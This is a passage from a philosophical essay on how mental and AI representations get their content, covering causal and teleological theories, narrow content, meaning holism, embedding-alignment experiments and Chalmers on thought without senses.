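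Dretske answered that a state acquires its content during a period of learning. If someone trains the program while only the lamp ever shines, its reading comes to mean that the lamp is on, and the same reading is a mistake when headlights cause it later. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning ends. He added that any headlights during training would have produced the same reading, so the reading was already correlated with both the lamp and headlights.

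Fodor's own solution, from the late 1980s, relies on the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses. On a dark night, someone may see a cow and think "horse". Cows cause this thought only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing it, cows would too. But if the person stopped mistaking cows for horses, horses would still cause the thought. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. He proposed that a symbol means the thing whose power to cause it doesn't depend in this way on other things' power to cause it.

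In the lamp room, the lamp and the headlights both affect sensor 1 by shining on it. Both effects therefore depend on the sensor's response to light, and neither depends on the other, so on this proposal the reading means that there is light at the sensor. This is about the most favourable result an externalist theory offers to someone who thinks sensory inputs are basic, because the content doesn't seem to depend on any other variable in the model.

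But Fodor's rule doesn't handle malfunctions. Suppose that sensor 1 also outputs 1 whenever its circuit overheats. We would naturally call this an error. But the overheated circuit would output 1 even if the sensor had never responded to light. Its effect doesn't depend on the effect of light, so Fodor's rule gives us no reason to exclude it, and the reading seems to mean "light or an overheated circuit". Critics also ask why a person's mistaken use of "horse" for cows depends on their use of it for horses. The natural explanation is that the person uses "horse" to mean horses, but Fodor can't rely on that without assuming what he set out to explain.

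### What a state is for

We call the overheated sensor's reading an error because the sensor is supposed to detect light. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed from the 1980s on, explains content in terms of such functions.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise did nothing to help. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, which is why we can say something is wrong with it. Likewise, some neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in a certain part of the scene. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that, on this view, those neurons represent edges because natural selection favoured them for detecting edges. If one fires when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene.

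A state can have a function that it doesn't usually perform. A prey animal may do best to flee at every rustle in the grass, because a needless escape does it far less harm than a missed predator. Its alarm state may therefore be false most of the time and still represent predators. This is hard to explain if content depends only on correlation.

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, has generalised the theory from natural selection to any kind of optimisation. In his version, a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He argues that this explains why a map is about its territory and not the reverse. Correlation can't explain this, because it is symmetric. In the lamp room, sensor 1's reading and the lamp's state each provide about 0.53 bits of information about the other. But an engineer adjusted the sensor to match the lamp, not the other way round.

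In many cases, this explanation is incomplete, because the engineer must have had some idea of lamps, and we still have to explain how that idea got its meaning. But natural selection optimises without having any ideas, so the explanation can stop with natural selection.

A defender of observations could even use Demski's version of teleosemantics to argue that the states of a pure predictor are about its inputs. If training adjusts a program's numbers only to bring its predicted readings closer to the readings that arrive, then its predictions have been optimised to reflect readings, and nothing has been optimised to reflect the lamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a language model's immediate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from any wider function it may have, and they think the immediate function doesn't connect the model to the world.

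That defence would require giving up premise 2, because the content would come from the program's training, and the finished program needn't contain any record of that training. If an engineer had arrived at exactly the same numbers by checking h against the lamp every minute, h would be about the lamp.

### The Sensorigraph

These theories also strengthen the objection that sensorimotor grounding only ties one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this objection with an imaginary brain implant, the Sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a stream from what came before.

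The network would link the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the movements of a kick as thoroughly as any person does. If connections to sensory states were enough for meaning, its states would be as meaningful as ours. But Coelho Mollo and Millière maintain that the network never interacts with footballs and has only data that people produced by interacting with them, just as a language model has only text that people wrote. They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

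Daniel C's induction would assign a class of sensory histories to every state of this network. If we still wonder whether those states are about footballs, then we haven't answered the question by describing their content in terms of sensory histories.

A causal theorist could still deny that the network lacks contact with the world, because footballs caused the original sensations, which caused the recordings, which shaped the network. Recordings lengthen the causal chain, but seeing a ball also involves a chain, through light and nerves. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves allow that indirect causes can contribute to content. The example therefore shows that sensorimotor links and reference are different, but leaves open whether this network has both.

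### A man with no past

If content depends on history, something without a history can't have content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends, and seems to write philosophy. Since natural selection and learning played no part in producing Swampman, teleosemantics implies that his states aren't about anything. Davidson also thought that Swampman meant nothing by his words, because he had never met the friends he seemed to recognise or learned the words he seemed to use.

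Many people find this hard to accept. Lyre groups Swampman with other imaginary "semantic zombies", which behave as if their states had content, though those states have none. We usually explain what people do by the content of their states. When Swampman is thirsty, he goes to the kitchen, and the obvious explanation is that he thinks there is water there. If a theory rules out this explanation, its defenders need to offer another one.

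Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion. They compare content with being a heart or having a disease, which we understand through the history and biology of real organisms, and they don't think our reactions to an impossible coincidence should decide what content is. The conclusion is also less drastic than it sounds. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, on some leading theories learning can establish content without any earlier selection, so Swampman would begin to acquire contents as soon as he started to learn from his surroundings.

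A copied program isn't in Swampman's position, because it has its structure as a result of the original's training. A closer match would be a disk error that happened to produce the lamp program from random data. Connected to the two light sensors, that program would be just as useful as the original for finding out about the lamp. If we care about what we can learn from a program, we will probably say that h is about the lamp in both cases, which favours a theory based on present correlations. But history is harder to do without if we want to know when the program has made a mistake, since a program that nobody designed or trained isn't supposed to do anything.

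### Functions that don't settle the matter

Even a complete history may not settle what a state means. A toad snaps at small, long shapes that move like worms, including strips of cardboard in the laboratory. Millikan focuses on the systems that use a state, and a toad's digestion benefits only if what it catches is food. On her view, the toad's state means something like "food here", so the toad is wrong about the cardboard. Neander focuses on what the visual system can respond to, and concludes that the state means something like "small, long thing moving like a worm". The toad is then right about the cardboard, even though it isn't food. Natural selection doesn't clearly favour either answer, because in the toad's normal habitat such shapes were usually food.

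The same problem arises in the lamp room. Suppose an engineer spends a month adjusting the program in a room with one lamp and no windows. During that month, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is up and exactly when the room is bright. Later, somebody puts in a window, and h is 1 on a sunny morning with the lamp off. The program has made a mistake if h means that the lamp is on, but not if it means that the room is bright, and the month of adjustments is consistent with either meaning.

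The engineer may have had the lamp in mind, but then the engineer's thoughts determine what h is about. Without them, the record of optimisation has much the same weakness as a record of observations, since it can't distinguish possibilities that always coincided. It does rule out many others. The readings alone would allow h to be about somebody sitting on a sofa, but nothing in that month would fit that interpretation. Function narrows down content a great deal, and simple systems may have no more precise content than this.

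### Narrow content

Internalists about content can accept much of this and still hold that an important kind of content depends only on an agent's inner state. They call this narrow content and distinguish it from wide content, which also depends on the agent's surroundings. On this view, the thoughts of Putnam's two men have the same narrow content but different wide content.

The main reason to believe in narrow content is that it seems to explain behaviour. Both men will fill a glass from the tap if they are thirsty, and the chemistry of the liquid doesn't affect what they do until they drink it. Lyre mentions the corresponding objection to externalism, that wide content doesn't cause anything.

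An externalist can reply that whether the program is a sufficient explanation depends on what we want to explain. Suppose both robots turn left whenever s1 is 1. Their shared program explains why both turn left. But robot A is turning away from light and robot B from heat, and the program alone doesn't explain that difference. If robot A carries photographic film and robot B carries ice, we need the wide contents to understand why each robot's behaviour protects its cargo.

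In 1987 Fodor suggested treating narrow content as a function from surroundings to wide contents. The man's word "water" refers to H2O if he is on Earth and to XYZ if he is on Twin Earth. Similarly, the readings 10 mean "bright and cool" with robot A's wiring and "dark and warm" with robot B's. Daniel C's content over histories fits this description well. It is the same for agents with the same program, and it becomes content over environments once we add the wiring.

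Premise 2 then holds, because narrow content by definition depends only on what is inside. But narrow content may not be content at all. Until we specify the wiring, the readings don't represent the room as being any particular way, so nothing about the room could make them false. Fodor's narrow content is a rule for determining content, not content itself, and he had given up the idea by the mid-1990s, when he decided that psychology could do without it.

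Other internalists try to give narrow content more substance. David Chalmers identifies a thought's narrow content with the ways the world could turn out to be, for all the thinker can tell, that would make the thought true. The narrow content of "water" is then roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here", which picks out different liquids on the two planets. Such content can be true or false, but to have it the thinker needs other concepts, such as "lake", "drinkable" and "here". A bare reading of 1 has no such description attached. At most, we could give it a description like "whatever normally causes this input is happening", but a program that used only the number 1 would have no way to express "normally" or "causes".

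So narrow content has a thin form that sensory inputs can have by themselves, and richer forms that seem to need support from the rest of the model. Daniel C's argument as a whole requires content that belongs to the inputs alone and is also about the world, and neither the thin form nor the richer ones provide that.

### Is it cheating to look outside?

A defender of premise 2 might suspect that any appeal to the outside world brings in meaning that somebody else has already supplied. A well-known rule forbids this. Taddeo and Floridi call it the zero semantical commitment condition, and in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) they used it to judge eight attempts to solve Harnad's problem. A solution may not assume that the system starts with any meaningful states, and it may not let anyone who already understands the symbols supply their meanings from outside. The system can have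 other resources, such as sensors, memory and the ability to compute. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that all eight attempts broke the rule and that the problem was still open.

By this standard, Daniel C's proof doesn't solve the grounding problem, because it assumes that sensory inputs have meaning. The version for interpreters who know the sensor interface doesn't solve it either, because the interpreter supplies the meaning. These failures don't count against the proof as a way of interpreting AI systems, since Daniel C never offered it as a solution to Harnad's problem.

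But the rule doesn't support premise 2. It excludes outside meanings, but not a wire, the fact that light causes a voltage, or the fact that evolution favoured certain neurons, since none of these is a meaning. Causal and teleological theories are attempts to explain content using facts of this kind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière impose a very similar restriction when they insist on relations that don't already involve meaning. Someone could therefore follow the rule strictly and still hold that most of what fixes content lies outside the model. These theories may not all follow the rule, however. Fodor's theory breaks it if mistakes about cows depend on horses only because of what the person means, and Demski's breaks it whenever the optimising is done by an engineer who already has the concept of a lamp.

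Taddeo and Floridi later proposed a solution in which a symbol first gets its meaning from the internal states that go with an agent's actions. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) argues that no solution, including theirs, can satisfy their condition. He suggests rethinking the problem, particularly the role of a system's goals in it.

Müller's suspicion is understandable if the rule also forbids goals. An agent with goals already seems to have states that are about something, namely what it is trying to achieve, while an agent without goals has little reason to use one symbol instead of another. Teleosemantics offers a way to avoid both problems, because selection can give an agent's mechanisms functions before the agent wants anything. For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar has mechanisms that selection favoured for finding food, and we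 can say so without supposing that it thinks about sugar. If such functions are enough to give rise to content, that content originates in a history of selection that the bacterium's present state doesn't record.

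## Can meaning come from relations among concepts instead of a base?

Perhaps sensory inputs have no content of their own because no single variable does. On this view, which philosophers call holism about content, there are no primitives. Every variable, including s1, gets its meaning from its relations to others, so there is no privileged place to start an interpretation. Most holists count connections to the senses and to action among these relations, and deny only that these connections come first. This seems to distinguish their view from Harnad's dictionary, where every entry explains characters only with more characters.

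### Quine's argument about evidence

Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that modern empiricism rested on two mistaken beliefs. One was reductionism, the belief that every meaningful statement is equivalent to a statement built from terms for immediate experience. Carnap had failed to find such translations, but many empiricists still accepted a weaker version, that each statement, taken by itself, has its own range of experiences that would confirm it or count against it.

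Quine replied that we never test a statement by itself. Suppose someone believes the lamp is on and expects sensor 1 to read 1, but it reads 0. They could decide that the lamp is off, or that it is on and the sensor has failed or is covered by a coat. The reading shows that at least one of their beliefs is wrong, but not which one. Quine thought we could keep any statement, whatever we experienced, if we changed enough of the others. He also thought we could revise any statement. Some people had even proposed giving up a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

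The lamp program shows the same dependence. If it treats both sensors as right nine times out of ten, a reading of 1 from sensor 1 and 0 from sensor 2 gives h = 1 a probability of 0.5. If it treats sensor 1 as right only half the time, the same readings give a probability of 0.1, because only sensor 2's reading affects the result.

This argument is about evidence, which is distinct from what it is evidence for, as a thermometer reading is distinct from a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains that the argument leads to a conclusion about meaning if we add the premise that a sentence's meaning is its method of verification. Many philosophers now reject that premise. But anyone who identifies the meaning of "the lamp is on" with a class of sensory histories accepts something very close to it, so Quine's argument is a problem for them. Daniel C's induction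 avoids the problem by assigning histories to values that the program calculates, such as the probability 0.5, rather than to the claim that the lamp is on.

Quine's holism allows observations to come first as evidence. He thought of our beliefs as a network with experience at its edge, and in later work he accepted that some short sentences, such as "it's raining", have their own connection to sensory stimulation.

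### What does "chase" mean?

Conceptual role semantics leads to holism more directly, by defining a concept's meaning as the part it plays in thought. The clearest case is "and". Someone who accepts "it's cold" and "it's dark" can infer "it's cold and it's dark", and can infer either half from the whole. Anyone who uses a word according to these rules means "and" by it, and there seems to be nothing else to know about its meaning. Causal theories have trouble with such words, because it is hard to think of anything that causes us to say "unless" in the way that horses may cause us to say "horse".

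"Chase" has a more complicated role. If we see a dog running after a cat, we may conclude that the dog is chasing it. We can then infer that the dog is trying to catch the cat but hasn't yet, and that the cat is probably frightened. If it's our dog, we call it back. So the role includes links from perception to beliefs, among beliefs, and from beliefs to action.

Philosophers disagree about which of these connections are part of a concept's meaning. Block describes three positions in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*. Atomists say none are. Molecularists include a few, for example by defining "chase" as "try to catch", so that people with different theories about animals can share the concept. Holists include the concept's place in a whole theory, or even in everything the person believes. In these terms, the claim that each sensory variable is basic is atomism about sensory variables.

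Holists usually argue that some inferences matter to meaning and that we have no principled way to separate them from the rest. Molecularists seem to need a distinction that Quine also attacked, between what is true because of meaning, such as that chasing involves trying to catch, and what is true because of how the world is, such as that dogs chase cats. Quine argued that nobody had explained this distinction without going in a circle. Many philosophers have since become more optimistic about it, though it remains controversial. But the argument for holism seems weaker than its defenders suppose. Even if we can't draw an exact line between the inferences that matter to meaning and those that don't, it doesn't follow that they all matter, just as the lack of an exact temperature at which water becomes hot doesn't mean that all water is hot.

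Versions of the theory also differ over how far a role extends. Gilbert Harman included perception, action and even things in the thinker's surroundings. Ned Block kept the role inside the head and added reference as a separate part of meaning. For Robert Brandom, inference is a social practice in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments. Brandom starts his account of meaning from whole sentences, while Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Brandom Beleaguered*, prefer to start from words that refer to things.

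### Byrnes on "cold"

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn and what this implies for AI safety, explains the concept of cold by its relations, even though it seems closely connected to a particular sensor, the nerve endings in the skin that respond to low temperatures. In his account, as the brain learns to predict its inputs, it forms a concept that we call "cold" and learns that this concept goes with shivering and ice. Byrnes thinks the concept is just "the sum total of its associations" with other concepts, sensory input and motor output.

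Someone who discussed this with Byrnes online explained why the nerve signal wouldn't be enough by itself. If we knew only that some sensors activate some concept, the concept would be "completely shapeless". We could begin to interpret it if we also knew that it makes a person strongly expect to shiver and, less strongly, think of snow.

On this account the senses matter, because the concept would change if it lost its connection to the nerve endings, but it would also change if it lost its connection to shivering. Sensory input comes first in learning, since the brain forms the concept to predict that input, but it is no more basic to the concept's meaning than the other connections are.

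Someone who thinks observations are the source of all meaning can reply that sensory associations differ from the others. The association between "cold" and "snow" connects two parts of the brain, while nerve endings connect "cold" to something outside the brain. This is a good reason to give sensory connections a special place in explaining how "cold" can be about temperature. But the difference is in what causes the signal, and it doesn't show that the signal would mean anything without the other associations.

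### What relational completeness has in common with holism

Daniel C pairs each value with the function that computed it, so every derived variable already gets its content through relations. He and the holist therefore disagree about derived variables only over which relations count. In his induction, the relations that count lead from each variable back to the inputs. A holist also counts what the model goes on to do with the variable, as when "cold" leads to an expectation of shivering. Daniel C's later component u, which describes how an object relates to its users, is a step toward the holist's view.

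His version has the advantage that content can stay the same when some of the relations change. Suppose a programmer replaces XOR with two steps, one checking whether at least one sensor reads 1 and the other checking that they don't both read 1. An output of 1 now depends on different intermediate variables, but it still corresponds to the readings {01, 10}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that even if everything that determines words' meanings is interconnected, it doesn't follow that every change in those determinants changes a meaning, so full holism needs a further argument.

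### Could two people share a concept?

The main objection to holism comes from Fodor and Lepore (1992). If all of a person's beliefs about dogs contribute to what they mean by "dog", then two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs mean different things by the word. The difference also spreads to other words, because "dog" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia".

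Suppose Ann believes that dogs are good pets and Ben says they aren't. If holism is true, he isn't denying what she believes, because he means something else by "dog". Ann can't change her mind about it either, because by the time she rejects the sentence, it no longer expresses the thought she used to accept. Psychology has a similar difficulty. We expect thirsty people to drink if they think there is a glass of water in front of them, but according to holism, no two people would ever have exactly that thought. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), Fodor rejected holism because of this threat to psychological laws and because he thought holism led to relativism.

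Many holists reply that similar concepts are good enough. Ann and Ben agree that dogs are animals, bark and descend from wolves, so "dog" plays almost the same role for both, and they can have a real argument about pets. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) accepts that holism faces the problems Fodor and Lepore raise in principle, but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

Fodor and Lepore answered that we can't explain similar concepts without assuming some identical ones. We said that Ann and Ben both believe that dogs are animals, but this assumes they mean the same by "animal". If their concepts of an animal are only similar too, we have to compare their other beliefs about animals, and the same question arises for the concepts in those beliefs. This is a strong objection to counting shared beliefs. It also gives empiricists a reason to want a base, because the comparison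 could stop at sensory inputs that Ann and Ben have in common.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a different way to stop it. We can measure how close each of Ann's concepts is to her other concepts, do the same for Ben, and compare the two patterns of distances. We don't have to decide beforehand that any concept of hers is the same as one of his.

### Strawberries after physics

The objection also matters for Daniel C's project, which needs concepts that survive a change of theory. If holism is true, someone who learns about the particles in a strawberry no longer has quite the same concept of a strawberry. An AI system that kept learning would keep changing all its concepts, and people would have to reinterpret them each time.

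Similarity can help if we know what the concept is for. If we want a system to grow strawberries, it has to keep applying the concept to the same fruit, but its description of what the fruit consists of can change. Externalists have a good explanation for this. Chemists changed many of their beliefs about water when they discovered its composition, but they had been studying the same liquid all along.

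Starting from observations doesn't by itself make concepts stable. For example, the lamp program has a state in which it gives h = 1 a probability above 0.5. If the program treats both sensors as right 90 percent of the time, only the readings 11 produce this state, so the state's class is {11}. If the program then learns that sensor 1 is right only 60 percent of the time, the readings 01 give h = 1 a probability of 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the class becomes {01, 11}. If the class is the state's meaning, that meaning has changed. But we would naturally say that the program still has the same concept of the lamp and has learned something about a sensor.

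### Matching concepts by their distances

Churchland's proposal works only if patterns of distances are distinctive enough. Suppose one system has the concepts "cat", "dog" and "plane", and a second has three unlabelled items, P, Q and R. There are six ways to pair them up. The table gives three possible sets of distances for the first system. In each case, the second system has the same three distances, but we don't know which item matches which concept.

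| Cat to dog | Cat to plane | Dog to plane | Pairings that fit exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

In the first row, suppose P and R are 2 apart, Q and R are 8 apart, and P and Q are 9 apart. Q must be the plane, since it isn't part of the closest pair. R is 8 from Q, so R is the cat, which leaves P as the dog. In the second row we can still find the plane, but we can't tell the cat from the dog. In the third row we can't identify any of the three from the distances. Larger sets can have symmetries too. If four concepts lie at the corners of a square, 8 of the 24 possible pairings fit, because we can turn or flip the square without changing the distances.

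Distances in real systems never agree exactly, so researchers look for the pairing with the smallest error. For every pair of items, they square the difference between its distances in the two systems, then add up the results. In the first row, the correct pairing has an error of 0. If we swap the cat and the dog, the error is 1 + 1 = 2, but if we swap the cat and the plane, it is 49 + 49 = 98. A little noise in the measurements could therefore make us confuse the cat with the dog, but probably not with the plane.

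### Pictures and words

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used this approach to match words in different languages without a dictionary. They relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, texts or images. Things with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together.

Matching images with words is harder, because the two models learn from different kinds of data. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried it with ten categories of photographs, such as cats and airplanes. For each category, they averaged an image model's embeddings of the photographs and separately averaged a language model's embeddings of short descriptions. They then searched the 3,628,800 possible pairings for the one that best preserved the distances between categories.

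A random pairing would get 10 percent of the categories right on average, and most of the models did better. The best image model, DINOv2, reached 80 percent on one collection of photographs and 100 percent on another with the same ten categories. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, so the result doesn't depend on its having been trained on which words go with which pictures.

Matching was harder with more categories. For two collections of 100 categories each, Schnaus and colleagues selected subsets in which the image and language distances agreed especially well, which required knowing the correct pairs in advance. Even then, accuracy was high mainly for subsets of fewer than 40 categories. They also made a classifier without labelled images by sorting photographs into ten clusters and matching the clusters with words. At best, it labelled 51.1 percent of the photographs correctly.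 The researchers don't expect the method to work for arbitrary concepts, because symmetries can leave several equally good pairings and a concept like "freedom of speech" may appear in text but not in pictures.

### Translating between language models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched pairs of models that both represent text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without using embeddings of the same text from both. They usually trained it on a million embeddings from each model.

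A second network learns to distinguish the translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. The translator also has to preserve the relations between embeddings and to recover the original when it translates an embedding into the other model's space and back. When the researchers dropped either of these two requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell to about zero.

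A translated embedding counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 real embeddings came from the same text. For pairs of text models, 82 to 100 percent of translations were correct. Some of those models were so alike that their embeddings matched without translation, but the method also worked for pairs whose untranslated embeddings matched no more often than chance.

The method did much worse with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, where accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 percent. On medical records, which were very unlike its training texts, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the models. It also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92 percent with a million embeddings from the first model, 81 percent with 50,000, and only 1 percent with 10,000. So a shared structure may exist even when a learner doesn't have enough data to find it.

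### Do people and language models arrange colours alike?

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared people with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 93 colours. People saw pairs of colours and rated how different the two looked, while the language models received only the six-character codes that computers use for colours. The researchers also tested two standard ways of calculating colour differences. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB uses a formula designed to reflect human vision.

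The table compares each set of ratings with those of people with typical colour vision. The correlation measures how well the two sets agree when we already know which colours correspond. The match is the percentage of colours that the researchers paired correctly using only the distances. Guessing would pair about 1.1 percent correctly.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Match |
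|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4, but almost none of its colours match. Two systems can therefore agree well about which colours are similar without sharing enough structure to identify individual colours. This should make us cautious about the reply that holists need only similar roles, because we can't tell from a high overall similarity which concept in one system corresponds to which in the other.

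Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used the same method to compare groups of 128 people. Between two groups with typical colour vision, 51 percent of the colours matched on average, and for 94 percent the right colour was among the five best candidates. Two colour-blind groups matched each other about equally well. But between a typical group and a colour-blind one, only 3.8 percent matched, probably because reds and greens look similar to colour-blind people and very different to others.

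Each person rated only a small part of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers had to combine many people's answers. The results therefore don't show whether any two individuals arrange colours the same way. The philosopher Keith Allen raises a version of Fodor and Lepore's objection in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. If relations determine what each colour experience is, then someone who sees red differently must see every other colour differently too.

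### Does a match connect either system to the world?

Suppose three towns are 2, 8 and 9 kilometres apart. These distances match the first row of the distance table exactly, but a map of the towns isn't about a cat, a dog and a plane. As we'd expect from Newman's objection, having the same structure isn't enough to make the map about them.

A match like this could easily happen by chance with three items but is very unlikely with 93, so the match between GPT-4 and people needs an explanation. The obvious one is that both sets of ratings have a common source, but that source could be language, at least in part. Kawakita and colleagues point out that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English text. Similarly, image models learn from the photographs people choose to take, and language models learn from what people choose to write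 about. Their agreement is good evidence that they have learned some of the same patterns, but these may be patterns in what people record.

Even if both systems had learned directly from the world, the match between them wouldn't be what made them about the world. Robots A and B, with their crossed wires, have identical programs and therefore identical distances among their variables. A perfect structural match would pair the variable that responds to light in robot A with the one that responds to heat in robot B, which is the wrong translation.

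Matching is still useful to an interpreter who already understands one of the systems. Jha and colleagues took embeddings of company emails from a model they treated as unknown and translated them into the embedding space of a model they knew. For some pairs of models, they could then recover information from as many as 80 percent of the emails. Cryptologists who decipher an ancient script also rely on a language they already understand.

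A holist can answer that a concept's role should include its causal connections to things outside the thinker, as Harman proposed. The two robots' variables would then have different roles. This seems to be the best version of the relational view. But it implies that some of what determines meaning is outside the world model, which contradicts both premise 2 of Daniel C's argument and his claim that sensory inputs are complete.

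## Can there be content without the matching sense, or without any?

If all content comes from observation, an agent that has never observed anything can't think about anything. Many empiricists also hold that each kind of content needs its own sense, so that nobody can think about colour without having seen it. No thinker that we know of has gone without sensation entirely, so philosophers have to discuss the first claim using imaginary cases. Psychologists can test the claim about colour by studying people blind from birth, and language models trained only on text provide another test.

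### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. The thesis allows that someone who loses all their senses could go on thinking with what they learned earlier. Chalmers is mainly interested in whether it holds for every possible thinker, including AI systems. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that people need senses in order to think, but they rejected this broader version because they believed that angels think without senses.

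A typical sense takes in input from the outside world, produces a rich kind of experience, and represents things in an analogue way, somewhat as a picture does. But not every case has all three features. Picturing a lamp with our eyes closed involves no outside input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor that outputs only 0 or 1 has no analogue representation. Chalmers counts anything with at least one of the three features as sensing. This makes the thesis easier to defend, since a thinker is a counterexample only if it lacks all three. He also counts the bodily senses, such as feeling where one's limbs are, but not introspection, our awareness of our own thoughts.

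Chalmers calls a being that thinks but has never been able to sense, or even to form mental images, a pure thinker. In the best-known similar case, the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. But the floating man has eyes and skin that he isn't using, and he might feel his body from the inside, so he isn't quite a pure thinker. Chalmers suggests imagining an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

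Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a system that thinks without senses, with no obvious contradiction, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. One reason would be a discovery that thinking has a hidden nature that requires senses, much as water turned out to be H2O. The imagined system would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to how humans do it, and adds that even a system that schminked would be on a par with a thinking person.

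Externalism about content might provide another reason, but its best arguments show only that some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam could invent a planet where "water" refers to a different liquid, but it's hard to invent one where "two" refers to a different number. Chalmers replies in the same way to theories that treat the body, or tools such as notebooks, as part of the mind. The usual arguments for these theories show only that some thinking depends on such things.

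A sceptic can object that we have only imagined a program that manipulates tokens, and that calling it a thinker assumes the tokens have meaning. This objection is reasonable, and Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. But the program's lack of senses doesn't seem to be the problem, since someone who doubts that it means anything by "two" probably won't change their mind if an engineer attaches a light sensor to it.

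### Many thoughts, one history

If pure thinkers are possible, they are a problem for anyone who identifies content with classes of sensory histories. Suppose a pure thinker, which has never received an observation, believes at the same moment that one plus one is two and that there are infinitely many primes. Only one sensory history, the empty one, could have led to either belief. On this view, the two beliefs therefore have the same content, although they are clearly different.

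The same problem arises in models with sensors. Suppose a programmer adds two functions to the lamp program, one that checks whether 7 is prime and one that checks whether 8 is even. Both output 1 whatever the sensors read, so both outputs correspond to the class {00, 01, 10, 11}. Daniel C can still tell the outputs apart by their functions, but then the sensor readings play no part in the distinction.

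A defender of observations could say that a pure thinker observes its own thoughts. Chalmers also considers a pure thinker with introspection, which could notice patterns in its thoughts and develop a small science of what causes them. But these inner observations would come from the rest of the thinker's model, and premise 3 of Daniel C's argument rules that out for sensory variables.

Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could have concepts such as "I", "and", "object", "cause" and "truth". It could wonder whether anything outside it causes its thoughts, and consider the hypothesis that certain quantities obey certain laws. But it couldn't fully have the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud". At best it would resemble Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It would know space only as a mathematical structure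 and would lack practical concepts of walking or dancing. It couldn't think about a particular thing in its surroundings as "that", and arguably couldn't have our concepts of water or Barack Obama, because it has no connection to either.

These limits support much of the empiricist's view. Nearly everything a pure thinker could think about the outside world concerns structure, and Newman objected that we learn almost nothing about what the world contains from a purely structural claim. The pure thinker's thoughts are somewhat more informative because it also has the concept of a cause. If Chalmers is right, an empiricist can still say that we need observation to think about lamps, but not that we need it for all content.

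### Are all concepts made of perceptions?

An empiricist could rule out pure thinkers by showing that every concept, including "two", consists at least partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. Chalmers calls this claim strong concept empiricism. Weak concept empiricism is the claim that this is true of at least some concepts, with "red" as the obvious example.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defended the strong claim in 1999. In his theory, the brain stores parts of the activity that occurs when we perceive cars, and we think about cars by partly re-enacting that activity. He extended this to abstract concepts such as truth. When someone says there is a balloon above a cloud, we simulate the scene, compare the simulation with what we see, and call the statement true if they match. In his view, our concept of truth comes from experiences of such matches. But noticing a match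 requires awareness of our own mental processes. Barsalou counts this awareness as a kind of perception, while Chalmers doesn't count it as sensing.

Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou found some support for the theory in 2003. People took longer to confirm that a blender can be loud just after confirming that cranberries can be tart than just after confirming that leaves can rustle. Switching between senses also slows perception, so the result suggests that thinking about a blender's noise uses some of the same processes as hearing it.

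The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Furnishing the Mind* that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. If perceptual representations can do everything we need concepts to do, we have no reason to suppose that the mind has any other kind of representation. He argued that we can think about things we can't perceive because perceptual representations can track them through their signs. For example, a doctor's mental image of a certain rash could track the virus that causes it.

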